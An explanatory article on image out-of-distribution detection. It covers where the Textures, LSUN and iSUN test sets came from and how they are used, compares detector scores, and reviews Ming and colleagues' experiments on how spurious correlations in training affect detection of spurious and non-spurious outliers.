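# Non-spurious out-of-distribution test sets (Textures, LSUN, iSUN) and what they show about a detector

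## How outlier detectors are tested, and what makes a test set non-spurious

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a model learned in training. Image classifiers need it because an ordinary classifier cannot abstain and assigns one of its training labels to every image. A network that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds will also label a photograph of a cat as one of the two, possibly with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

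The usual remedy is to pair the classifier with a detector that rejects such inputs. To test one, researchers mix images from the classifier's own test set with images from an unrelated collection and count how many of the unrelated images the detector accepts. Textures (photographs of surfaces and patterns), LSUN and iSUN (both photographs of scenes) are common choices because they seem to share neither the objects nor the surroundings of the training images. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call such test images non-spurious. How much a good result on them shows depends on the details of the test and on exactly what "non-spurious" means.

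### Score, threshold and error rates

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution and classes as the classifier's training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or outlier, is one whose true class is not among the training classes. Defining outliers by label is a convention. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes detecting new classes as the mainstream of the field, but notes that some researchers also want a detector to flag familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) follows the mainstream and requires that outliers share no labels with the training data. By this definition, an ordinary photograph of a boat is an outlier for the bird classifier, but a pencil drawing of a duck is not.

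A detector consists of a score S(x), a single number that is higher for inputs that resemble the training data, and a threshold λ. The detector accepts x if S(x) ≥ λ and rejects it otherwise. Developers typically set λ using only in-distribution (ID) images, at the value that accepts 95% of them. This fixes the share of ID images rejected at 5%, so the test then measures the share of outliers accepted.

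FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector wrongly accepts at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. The name can mislead because ID is conventionally the positive class, which makes a "false positive" an outlier the detector accepted rather than a false alarm. Some papers report the complement, the share of outliers caught, so 90.9% caught corresponds to an FPR95 of 9.1%.

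AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. A detector that guesses gets 50% and a perfect one 100%.

Suppose a test has 1,000 photographs of birds (ID) and 1,000 of other things (OOD). We rank the birds from highest score to lowest and place λ just below the 950th. If 300 of the other photographs score above λ, FPR95 is 30%. For AUROC, we compare every bird with every outlier, which makes a million pairs. If the bird scores higher in 920,000 of them, AUROC is 92%.

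FPR95 constrains AUROC only loosely. In the example, the 950 accepted birds all outscore the 700 rejected outliers, so the detector ranks those 665,000 pairs correctly. The 50 rejected birds all score below the 300 accepted outliers, so it ranks those 15,000 pairs incorrectly. The remaining 320,000 pairs could be ranked either way, so an FPR95 of 30% is compatible with any AUROC from 66.5% to 98.5%. The two measures can disagree in practice. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with Textures as the outliers. When they replaced one score with another, FPR95 improved from 59.28% to 52.79% but AUROC worsened from 88.50% to 85.22%.

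Neither number depends on how common outliers are in practice. If the detector in the example processed 10,000 images, 100 of them outliers, it would accept 30 outliers and reject 495 birds, so most of its rejections would be mistakes. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which changes with the proportion of outliers.

### Five scores

Experiments on spurious and non-spurious outliers often use five scores, all of which developers can compute from a trained network. MSP, ODIN and energy are output-based. They use the logits, the raw numbers f₁(x), …, f_K(x) that the network produces for its K classes. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The Mahalanobis and Gram scores are feature-based and use the network's internal layers.

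Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, scores each image by the largest of its K class probabilities. Outliers tend to get a lower top probability than ID images, even when that probability looks high on its own.

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a modification of MSP. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature T, which can be as large as 1,000, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The shift tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of outliers, which widens the gap between them. Liang and colleagues tuned both settings on 1,000 images held out from each outlier dataset, so their results depend on some prior knowledge of the outliers, although they report that the choice of tuning images seemed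 not to matter.

The energy score of Liu and colleagues is S(x) = log Σₖ exp fₖ(x), the negative of what physicists call free energy. Unlike the softmax, it keeps the overall size of the logits. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number get maximum softmax probabilities (MSP) of 1.0 and 0.99, which are nearly useless for telling them apart, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Switching between MSP and energy requires no retraining, so they still serve as substitutes for each other, for instance in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant disease.

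Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced the Mahalanobis score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the internal features of each training class, with one covariance matrix for all classes. The score is the negative squared distance from the input's features to the nearest class mean, measured relative to that covariance. The full version computes this score at several layers and takes a weighted sum, with weights learned on validation samples.

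*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) examines which features activate together. At each layer, it computes the correlations between pairs of channels as a Gram matrix, which researchers often use to encode texture and style. For each class, it records the smallest and largest value of each correlation among the training images. A test image's deviation is the total amount by which its correlations fall outside the ranges for its predicted class. Large deviations indicate an outlier, so S(x) is the negative of the deviation.

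### Two kinds of outlier

All five scores reflect how closely an image resembles the training data, but none of them separates resemblance in the object from resemblance in the background. If most waterbirds in the training set appear on water, a lake may affect the score as much as a beak does. Ming and colleagues based their account of outliers on this possibility.

They suppose that every image arises from two sets of features:

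x = τ(z_inv, z_e)

Here z_inv stands for the invariant features, which depend on the label y and define the class in every setting. The shape of a bird's beak and claws is an example. The environmental features z_e depend on the environment e and do not define the class, though they may correlate with it in training, as water backgrounds do with waterbirds. The function τ turns both kinds of features into pixels. The training data covers a set of labels 𝒴 and a set of environments ℰ, and the in-distribution is the union of the data from all the environments in ℰ.

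The two kinds of outlier follow from this directly. An OOD input must have a class outside 𝒴, so its first argument carries the features of some foreign class. That requirement leaves the second argument free. If the environment belongs to ℰ, the input is a spurious OOD input: it contains the training environment without any training class. If the environment lies outside ℰ as well, the input is non-spurious. With the bird classifier, whose classes are waterbird and landbird and whose environments are water and land, the possibilities are these:

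| | Environment in the training set | Environment not in the training set |
|---|---|---|
| **Class in the training set** | ID: a duck on a lake, or a duck in a wood | Known class in a new setting: a duck in a kitchen |
| **Class not in the training set** | Spurious OOD: a boat on a lake | Non-spurious OOD: a cat indoors |

The boat and the indoor cat are Ming and colleagues' examples. The duck in the kitchen falls outside the detection task as they understand it. A good classifier should label it a waterbird, and whether it does is a matter of generalisation. The duck in the wood counts as in-distribution even if such pictures are rare in training, since its class and its environment both appear in the training data.

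"Spurious" describes a link between environment and class that holds in the training set but does not define the class. The objects and backgrounds in the images are real. An image can be a spurious outlier even when the training set has no such link. In one of Ming and colleagues' training sets, half of the waterbirds appear on water and half on land, so the background does not indicate the class. They still count empty scenes of water and land as the spurious test set because those scenes contain the training environments. The environment does not have to be a background. For a classifier of hair colour trained on photographs of celebrities, they treat gender as the environment, and the spurious outliers are bald men.

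Ming and colleagues found that detectors let in far more spurious than non-spurious outliers, which is what gives the division its practical interest.

By these definitions, a test set is non-spurious only relative to a particular training set. The indoor cat is non-spurious for the bird classifier. The same photograph is a spurious outlier for a classifier of dog breeds trained on pictures taken in living rooms, and it is not an outlier at all for a classifier of cats and dogs. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a similar example with a classifier trained on dogs, foxes and wolves pictured against grass, autumn leaves and snow. A cat on grass is a spurious outlier for that classifier because grass is one of the training backgrounds, while a cat on a laptop is non-spurious.

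Researchers tend to reuse the same outlier sets across classifiers. Ming and colleagues use LSUN and iSUN as non-spurious sets for the bird classifier, the hair-colour classifier and a classifier of digits on coloured backgrounds. Each use depends on a separate claim about the images. They should contain no people for the hair-colour classifier, and neither water nor land for the bird classifier. The second condition is demanding for scene photographs, and only inspecting the images can show whether LSUN and iSUN meet it. The model is also little help with borderline cases, because it treats an environment as either inside or outside ℰ, while a real photograph may have a strip of lawn behind a window.

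### Near and far

Benchmarks more often sort outlier sets into near-OOD and far-OOD. This division uses different criteria from the spurious/non-spurious one, so far-OOD is not equivalent to non-spurious, and papers also define near and far differently. For Yang and colleagues, a near set differs from the training data only in its classes, while a far set also differs visibly in style or domain. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) makes a similar distinction between unseen classes from the same domain and images from other domains. Genç et al. (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, describe near sets as semantically or visually closer to the training classes, which includes two different kinds of closeness.

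Another option is to measure difficulty. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses the logarithm of the probability that an ensemble of classifiers mistakes the outliers for each training class, and places the boundary between near and far at a magnitude of 6.5. When the training data are handwritten digits and the outliers are pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST), the values run from −7.26 to −7.15, so the pair counts as far. Yang and colleagues list the same pair as near because they consider the background styles of the two datasets similar.

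The boat on the lake shows why near and far labels can't replace the spurious/non-spurious division. It would count as far in a benchmark based on meaning, because a boat is very different from a waterbird, but as near in one based on domain, because the image matches the training photographs in style and setting. Ming and colleagues regard spurious outliers as one form of closeness to the training data, independent of closeness in meaning. An outlier can also be close in meaning but non-spurious. For example, a jackal in a concrete enclosure is close in meaning to the wolf class in Zohrabi and colleagues' classifier, but it is non-spurious because concrete was not among the training backgrounds.

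Textures sits in the far group of all four OOD detection benchmarks that Yang and colleagues assembled, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the successor to their suite, classes most of the outlier sets in the literature as far. Yang and colleagues also report a complaint that the outliers in early benchmarks were easy, and that a detector could do well by picking up superficial differences between datasets. Near sets partly address this. CIFAR-100 comes from the same source as CIFAR-10, so differences in style give little help to a detector that has to separate them. But nobody chose the CIFAR-100 images to show a foreign object in a particular training environment, so a detector can be tested on a near set that contains no equivalent of the boat.

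## Where Textures, LSUN and iSUN came from and how they are used

Computer-vision researchers published Textures, LSUN and iSUN between 2013 and 2015. They made Textures to study how people describe surfaces, LSUN to train scene classifiers and iSUN to predict where people look. Later researchers reused the images to test outlier detectors and ignored most of the annotations.

### Textures

Textures is the usual short name for the Describable Textures Dataset, which Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues introduced in 2013. Their paper, *Describing Textures in the Wild*, aimed to get computers to describe surfaces with everyday adjectives such as striped, scaly or cracked. They began with 98 words from a psychological study, dropped unsuitable ones such as "corrugated", which describes shape, and merged near-synonyms, which left 47. Searches for these words on Google and Flickr produced about 100,000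 images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, discarded images that were poor, watermarked or not almost entirely filled by a texture. Three workers then voted on the candidates for each word. Cimpoi and colleagues checked the 200 or so most popular images for each word by hand and kept 120, or 5,640 in all.

The pictures measure between 300×300 and 640×640 pixels, according to *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026). Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 take 32×32-pixel images, so researchers have to shrink or crop the textures first.

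Because the 47 categories are adjectives, they can't coincide with a classifier's object labels. A picture labelled "striped" counts as an outlier whatever the striped thing is. Some pictures show more than a surface. *Describing Textures using Natural Language* (2020), which collected written descriptions of the images, left out the "freckled" and "potholed" categories (240 images, about 4% of the set) because they consist mainly of human faces and road scenes. A freckled face is a doubtful non-spurious outlier for Ming and colleagues' hair-colour classifier.

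### LSUN and iSUN

Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) built LSUN (Large-scale Scene Understanding) because they thought the available training sets had too few images per category. They aimed for about a million in each. They found candidates by searching Google Images for each scene name combined with hundreds of adjectives, such as "messy" or "sunny". People labelled a small sample, a network trained on that sample sorted the images it could classify with high confidence, and the rest went into another round. This produced 10 million images in ten scene categories and 59 million in 20 object categories. Outlier tests use only the scenes, which include classrooms, churches and bridges. The object categories would not work as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier because they include dogs and cars, which are among its training classes.

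Liang and colleagues adapted LSUN for CIFAR classifiers when they tested ODIN. They made two versions of the 10,000 images in LSUN's test set. LSUN (crop) contains a random 32×32 patch from each photograph, and LSUN (resize) contains the whole photograph shrunk to that size. Yu and colleagues had kept only images whose shorter side was more than 256 pixels, so a patch cut at full resolution covers less than a sixty-fourth of the picture and might show a piece of wall or sky.

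Whether the images are cropped or shrunk changes the results considerably. With a DenseNet, a common network design, trained on CIFAR-100, ODIN's FPR95 was 17.6% on the cropped images and 44.0% on the shrunken ones. With the same design trained on CIFAR-10, the order reversed, with 8.7% on the cropped images and 3.8% on the shrunken ones. Liang and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the distance between datasets, which they measured with the maximum mean discrepancy. This measure compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. Cropped sets tended to lie further from CIFAR-100, probably because a patch holds only local detail while a shrunken photograph keeps its overall layout. This does not explain why the order reversed on CIFAR-10.

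iSUN comes from research on saliency, the study of which parts of a picture draw the eye. Xu, Ehinger and colleagues (2015), in *TurkerGaze*, turned ordinary webcams into eye trackers. Mechanical Turk workers calibrated the tracker by playing browser games modelled on Angry Birds and Whac-A-Mole, then looked at photographs for 3.5 seconds each. The photographs came from SUN, a database of 397 kinds of scene, and Xu and colleagues chose ones with complete object annotations. They count 2,333 classes of object in the images, so these scenes are far from empty. An outlier test discards both the gaze data and the object annotations. Liang and colleagues took 8,925 of the pictures and shrank them to 32×32.

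LSUN and iSUN are closely related. Yu and colleagues took LSUN's ten scene categories from SUN, the source of iSUN's photographs, and two of the researchers worked on both projects. Detectors also score similarly on the two sets. In Liang and colleagues' main results, which cover two network designs and two training sets, FPR95 on LSUN (resize) and on iSUN always differs by less than six percentage points, for both MSP and ODIN. A detector that does well on both has therefore passed two similar tests, which is weaker evidence than passing two independent ones. The scores may be similar only partly because both sets contain scene photographs. Liang and colleagues also shrank images from TinyImageNet, a collection of object photographs, and the scores on those were often nearly as close to the LSUN scores. Shrinking itself may make the sets alike, and the released LSUN files are known to contain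 a resizing fault.

Researchers often use two other sets, SVHN (Street View House Numbers) and Places365, alongside these three. SVHN has more than 600,000 pictures of single digits, cropped from house-number signs in Google Street View. They are already 32×32, so CIFAR classifiers can take them unchanged. Places365 is another scene collection, with about 1.8 million training images in 365 categories. Tests of CIFAR classifiers commonly use 10,000 of its test images, shrunk to 32×32.

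### How borrowing became the convention

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using images from other datasets and realistic distortions of ordinary inputs as test outliers. They tested their CIFAR classifiers on photographs from SUN and on random noise. Against SUN, MSP reached an AUROC of 95% when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 and 91% when it was trained on CIFAR-100. Their image experiments did not use Textures, LSUN or iSUN.

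The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Hendrycks co-authored, says researchers borrowed existing datasets because this made evaluation easier. Earlier work on detecting anomalies with deep classifiers had often relied on low-quality or proprietary data.

Liang and colleagues wrote that they were following Hendrycks and Gimpel's setting, but they replaced SUN with TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN. Their prepared images then circulated separately from the original collections. Eduardo Dadalto shares copies on Hugging Face. *Dataset Card for LSUN (r) for OOD Detection* credits Liang, Li and Srikant with the outlier version, and *Dataset Card for LSUN (c) for OOD Detection* credits them with the cropped images. Both cards describe the images as unannotated, so they come without scene labels. Both also wrongly credit LSUN itself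 to Limin Wang and others, citing their 2016 paper on scene classification, when Yu and colleagues created it.

Textures was in use by 2020, when Liu and colleagues tested the energy score on it. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) assembled a suite of test sets for classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, which contains object photographs in 1,000 classes. They argued that results on small datasets might not transfer to larger ones. The FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.34% to 76.94% as they increased the number of training classes from 50 to 1,000.

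Their suite has four parts:

- 10,000 images from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, covering 110 plant classes
- 10,000 images from SUN, covering 50 nature-related scenes such as forests and icebergs
- 10,000 images from Places365, covering 50 scene categories
- all 5,640 images in Textures

Huang and Li picked classes by hand from the first three sources to avoid overlap with ImageNet's labels, but made no such selection from Textures.

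Detectors can rank differently on the four sets. For MSP, iNaturalist was the easiest set, with an FPR95 of 63.69%, and Textures the hardest, at 82.73%. The Mahalanobis score did best on Textures, at 52.23%, but accepted 96.34% of the iNaturalist images as in-distribution, and its AUROC there was 46.33%, worse than guessing. Papers usually report an average over the four sets, which hides differences of this size.

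Li helped develop ODIN, the energy score and this commonly used test suite. Li also co-wrote the paper with Ming and others that distinguishes spurious from non-spurious outliers.

### Use in 2026

Papers from 2026 still rely on these collections. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) improves existing scores by using the maximum and the spread of a network's internal activations, where most methods use only the average. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that adapt during use as image quality changes. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works with models that compare images with text, and calls Huang and Li's suite the "traditional Four-OOD" benchmark. The table lists the outlier sets in these papers and the earlier ones, but omits the separate near-OOD tests that some add.

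| Work | Training data | Outlier sets |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | SUN, noise |
| Liang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet and LSUN (each cropped and shrunk), iSUN, noise |
| Huang and Li | ImageNet-1k | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures |
| Hassan and colleagues | CIFAR | Textures, SVHN, Places, LSUN (cropped and shrunk), iSUN |
| Hassan and colleagues | ImageNet-1k | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures, OpenImage-O |
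| Lee, Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | SVHN, Places365, LSUN (shrunk), iSUN, Textures |
| Lee, Yang and colleagues | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-O, Places, SUN, iNaturalist, Textures |
| Xu, Xu and colleagues | ImageNet-1k | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures |

The sets also influence which methods researchers develop. Hassan and colleagues motivate their method by comparing a network's activations on CIFAR-10 and Textures, and showing that the maximum separates the two groups better than the average does. Their final results vary a good deal between sets. With the Swin-B network, their best variant's FPR95 averages 37.17% on the ImageNet tests and ranges from 16.01% on iNaturalist to 66.20% on Places.

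Lee, Yang and colleagues argue that a deployed system encounters outliers from its own surroundings. A self-driving car, for example, may well encounter an unfamiliar type of vehicle but practically never a medical scan. Their choice of outliers for CIFAR-100 is in some tension with this argument, because they use house numbers, scenes and textures. They apply the same artificial fog, blur or noise to the ID images and the outliers, which equalises image quality but doesn't put a foreign object into a training environment.

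### Discrepancies between descriptions

Papers give different counts of the images in iSUN. Xu, Ehinger and colleagues report 20,608, Liang and colleagues describe their 8,925 as the entire collection, and Lee, Yang and colleagues give around 6,000. The two smaller numbers probably come from a saliency competition. According to *End-to-end Convolutional Network for Saliency Prediction* (2015), the organisers of the 2015 LSUN challenge divided iSUN into 6,000 training, 926 validation and 2,000 test images. The total is 8,926, one more than Liang and colleagues used, and the training set alone matches the lowest figure. Lee, Yang and colleagues say they follow earlier work in using the shrunken version, so they may have tested on all 8,925 images and misdescribed the set.

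The number of images has little effect on a score's precision. At an FPR95 of 40%, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points with 6,000 images and 0.5 with 8,925. Using one name for different sets of images matters more. "Places" means a sample of the Places365 test images in tests of CIFAR classifiers, but 50 categories hand-picked by Huang and Li in tests of ImageNet classifiers. Hendrycks and Gimpel used "SUN" for a database of 397 scene types, while in the ImageNet suite it means 50 nature-related ones. "LSUN" without a version could mean either the cropped or the shrunken images, and scores on the two can differ widely.

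Papers also describe the screening differently. Xu, Xu and colleagues write that overlapping labels were removed by hand from the four ImageNet outlier sets, while Huang and Li report using the whole Textures dataset.

### Why researchers keep using these sets

The sets are convenient because a researcher can compare two lists of labels in minutes, whereas checking 10,000 photographs takes far longer. Comparing labels is safest for SVHN, where each picture is a close crop of one digit. It is less safe for scenes and textures, because a scene label names the place but not the objects in it, and a texture label doesn't name the object.

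The images are also free to download, and several sets come in the right size. Shared test sets let researchers compare a new method with older ones. Hassan and colleagues, for example, copy some of their competitors' ImageNet results from an earlier paper, which makes sense only if both papers used the same images. Anyone who switches to new outliers has to rerun every older method on them, so each paper that uses the standard sets gives later researchers another reason to use them.

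Finally, researchers can use these sets without knowing anything about the training environments. To build a spurious test for the bird classifier, a researcher must know its training backgrounds and find pictures of them without birds. CIFAR and ImageNet have no labels for surroundings, so a researcher building a similar test for them would first have to decide what their environments are. Pictures of house numbers or church interiors can be used to test any of these classifiers without that preparation.

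## Experiments that vary the spurious correlation in training

A detector might accept a photograph of an empty lake because the photograph resembles the training images, many of which contain water, or because the classifier has learned to treat water as evidence of a waterbird. Ming and colleagues measured the effect of such learned links by training one network design on several versions of the same dataset and running the resulting detectors on the same outliers. The versions differed in how strongly class and environment were correlated.

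The experiments date from 2021 and use ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. They cover three tasks, each with one spurious test set and three non-spurious ones. The main results are averages over four training runs.

### The three tasks

The bird classifier in the earlier examples comes from the Waterbirds dataset. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the dataset by placing birds from one photo collection on backgrounds from another, Places. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary network trained on these images labelled 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, which suggests it relied partly on the background.

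Ming and colleagues trained on versions of Waterbirds with a correlation r of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. r is both the share of waterbirds that appear on water and the share of landbirds that appear on land, so 0.5 means no correlation. The spurious outliers are scenes of water and land from Places, and the non-spurious sets are SVHN, LSUN and iSUN.

The second task uses the hair-colour classifier, with gender as the environment and bald men as the spurious outliers. The classifier is trained on celebrity portraits from CelebA to distinguish grey hair from any other colour. In the training set, 82.9% of the grey-haired people are men and 82.9% of the others are women, which Ming and colleagues round to r ≈ 0.8. The two common combinations have 6,136 images each, and the two rare ones have 1,262 each. The non-spurious sets are the same as for Waterbirds.

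ColorMNIST has two classes, handwritten zeros and ones, on coloured backgrounds. Zeros usually appear on red or purple, and ones on green or pink. In this task, r is the probability of each of the two colours associated with a digit, so a zero appears on red or purple with probability r each, and on green or pink with probability 0.5 − r each. There is no correlation at r = 0.25. The strongest setting, r = 0.45, puts 90% of zeros on red or purple, comparable to r = 0.9 in Waterbirds. The spurious outliers are the digits 5 to 9 on red and green. The non-spurious sets are Textures, LSUN and iSUN, and this is the only one of the three tasks that includes Textures.

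The 2022 conference version of Ming and colleagues' paper reports the same main figures for Waterbirds and CelebA as the preprint. Several other results appear only in the preprint, including the breakdown of ColorMNIST by correlation, the CelebA figures at a lower correlation, all the Gram score results, the figures for networks trained to ignore the environment, and the classifiers' accuracy on ID images.

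### Error rates as the correlation grows

The main comparison uses the energy score. The table gives its FPR95 in per cent, with the standard deviation over the four runs. The column headings show how many training images have a background typical of their class, so the columns correspond to r = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in Waterbirds and to r = 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 in ColorMNIST.

| Task | Test set | 50% (no correlation) | 70% | 90% |
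|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious | 59.89 ± 12.40 | 74.22 ± 13.12 | 74.39 ± 12.50 |
| Waterbirds | iSUN | 19.69 ± 10.66 | 43.22 ± 12.50 | 57.40 ± 15.54 |
| Waterbirds | LSUN | 22.60 ± 12.08 | 43.30 ± 16.66 | 52.68 ± 13.70 |
| Waterbirds | SVHN | 15.32 ± 5.05 | 25.53 ± 8.11 | 43.89 ± 23.80 |
| ColorMNIST | Spurious | 5.40 ± 1.81 | 13.5 ± 1.90 | 30.45 ± 10.42 |
| ColorMNIST | Textures | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 0.43 ± 0.49 | 9.93 ± 5.26 |
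| ColorMNIST | iSUN | 0.18 ± 0.19 | 0.25 ± 0.10 | 6.68 ± 4.23 |
| ColorMNIST | LSUN | 0.3 ± 0.28 | 0.63 ± 0.40 | 6.33 ± 4.93 |

On Waterbirds, the error rises on all four test sets when r increases from 0.5 to 0.9. The average over the three non-spurious sets goes from 19.2% to 51.3%, a larger increase than on the spurious set. Non-spurious tests can therefore detect some of the harm that a spurious correlation does. A researcher who compared the two networks using only house numbers and scene photographs would correctly conclude that the r = 0.9 network has the worse detector, but would underestimate its error on spurious outliers by 23 percentage points. Without a network trained on a weaker correlation for comparison, the researcher would have no sign of the problem.

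The averages are noisy. If the runs are independent, the 14.5-point rise on the spurious set has a standard error of about 8.8 points, so chance could plausibly have produced it. The 37.7-point rise on iSUN has a standard error of about 9.4 points and is much less likely to be due to chance. On Waterbirds, iSUN therefore gives stronger statistical evidence of harm than the spurious set. The SVHN figure at r = 0.9 is the least stable, with a standard deviation of 23.80, which means the best and worst of the four runs differ by at least 40 points.

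Ming and colleagues conclude from these results that detection gets worse as the correlation grows, and that spurious outliers are harder to detect than non-spurious ones at every level of correlation. The Waterbirds averages fit both conclusions, but they don't show that the correlation makes spurious outliers harder. The gap between the two kinds of test is already 41 points at r = 0.5, where the background doesn't predict the class, and it shrinks to 23 points at r = 0.9. Much of the difficulty of the water and land scenes must therefore come from something other than the correlation, and the simplest explanation is their resemblance to the training images.

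The rise in non-spurious error is harder to explain. Some LSUN and iSUN photographs may contain water or vegetation, which would make them spurious outliers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the error also rises on house numbers, and on Textures in the ColorMNIST task. Another possible cause is that a classifier trained on correlated data gives low scores to birds on unusual backgrounds. Accepting 95% of the ID images would then require a lower threshold, which lets in more outliers of every kind. Ming and colleagues did not test this explanation.

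The AUROC figures are at least consistent with it. Between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7, FPR95 on iSUN more than doubles, while AUROC barely moves, from 91.88% to 91.81%. The lowest-scoring ID images affect FPR95 much more than AUROC. LSUN and SVHN follow the same pattern, with AUROC changing by less than one point. On the spurious set, AUROC falls from 88.54% to 80.98%. Reporting only AUROC on the usual sets would therefore have revealed almost no damage at r = 0.7.

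The effect of the correlation is clearer on ColorMNIST. Without the correlation, the detector accepts only 5.40% of the spurious digits, so a familiar background colour causes few errors by itself. At a moderate correlation of r = 0.35, the spurious error reaches 13.5%, with little variation between runs, while the error on each non-spurious set stays below 1%. The non-spurious sets show a clear effect only when the correlation is strong, at r = 0.45, where the error is 9.93% on Textures, 6.68% on iSUN and 6.33% on LSUN, compared with 30.45% on the spurious digits.

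CelebA adds little on this point because Ming and colleagues could vary the correlation only slightly. They reduced r from 0.8 to 0.7 by removing images, and stopped there because training on even fewer images might have become unstable. FPR95 fell from 71.28% to 70.18% on bald men, from 18.85% to 15.48% on LSUN, from 17.35% to 15.28% on iSUN and from 5.63% to 5.39% on SVHN. All four changes are in the expected direction but small compared with the variation between runs.

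Ordinary classification accuracy would have been an even weaker warning sign. On Waterbirds it fell from 96.93% at r = 0.5 to 96.64% at r = 0.7 and 94.67% at r = 0.9, and on ColorMNIST it stayed above 99.9% throughout.

### Five detectors compared

Ming and colleagues then applied all five scores to networks trained with a spurious correlation of r = 0.7 for Waterbirds, about 0.8 for CelebA and 0.45 for ColorMNIST. The table shows FPR95 in per cent, with the non-spurious columns averaged over three test sets.

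| Score | Waterbirds, non-spurious | Waterbirds, spurious | CelebA, non-spurious | CelebA, spurious | ColorMNIST, non-spurious | ColorMNIST, spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 47.53 | 74.68 | 22.60 | 83.70 | 3.15 | 42.99 |
| ODIN | 34.06 | 77.25 | 11.49 | 81.07 | 1.88 | 38.06 |
| Energy | 37.35 | 74.22 | 13.94 | 71.28 | 7.65 | 30.45 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.80 | 69.35 | 2.33 | 78.75 | 0.04 | 14.97 |
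| Gram | 0.65 | 58.25 | 3.11 | 81.21 | 0.05 | 4.33 |

Every score does worse on the spurious outliers than on the non-spurious ones in every task, and the gap is largest for the feature-based scores on Waterbirds. Replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis score there cuts the non-spurious error from 47.53% to 0.80%, but it cuts the spurious error only from 74.68% to 69.35%. The Mahalanobis detector therefore rejects 99% of the house numbers and scene photographs but still accepts more than two-thirds of the empty water and land scenes.

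The ranking of the detectors also changes on CelebA. Gram falls from second of the five on the non-spurious sets to fourth on bald men, while energy rises from fourth to first. A developer choosing between these two scores using only SVHN, LSUN and iSUN would pick Gram, which accepts about ten percentage points more of the bald men than energy does.

Gram trails ODIN by only 0.14 points on bald men, so its exact rank means little, but its decline also shows in AUROC. Gram has the highest AUROC of the five scores on the non-spurious sets, at 98.96%, and drops to 68.58% on bald men, about level with MSP, the weakest. Energy's first place on bald men does not hold by AUROC, where Mahalanobis is slightly ahead, at 83.12% against 82.04%.

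The ranking of the scores changes less in the other tasks. On Waterbirds, switching from MSP to ODIN lowers the non-spurious error by 13 points but raises the spurious error by almost 3. On ColorMNIST, energy is the worst score on the non-spurious sets but beats both MSP and ODIN on the spurious digits. The two feature-based scores lead on both kinds of outlier in these two tasks, and on ColorMNIST they keep much of their advantage on the spurious set, where Gram lowers the error to 4.33%. A score that does well on non-spurious outliers therefore sometimes does well on spurious ones too, but we can't tell from the non-spurious results when this will happen.

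Ming and colleagues write that the Mahalanobis score gives the largest improvement on spurious outliers, but in their table Gram does better on both Waterbirds and ColorMNIST. The conference version omits the Gram column and refers readers to the preprint for the full table, so the preprint is the only source for Gram's ranking.

The feature-based results also depend on how Ming and colleagues computed the scores. Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that Ming and colleagues combined features from all the network's layers, which requires an additional set of outliers for validation. When Zhang and Ranganath used only the last layer before the outputs, feature-based detection of spurious outliers was sometimes worse than output-based detection, even under strong correlations. The advantage of the Mahalanobis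 score on spurious outliers may therefore come partly from the extra layers and the tuning.

### Which class the spurious outliers received

Ming and colleagues checked whether the environment drives the classifier's output by looking at the labels it gave to the spurious outliers. On average, it labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. In the hair-colour task, it labelled 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired, the class that is mostly men.

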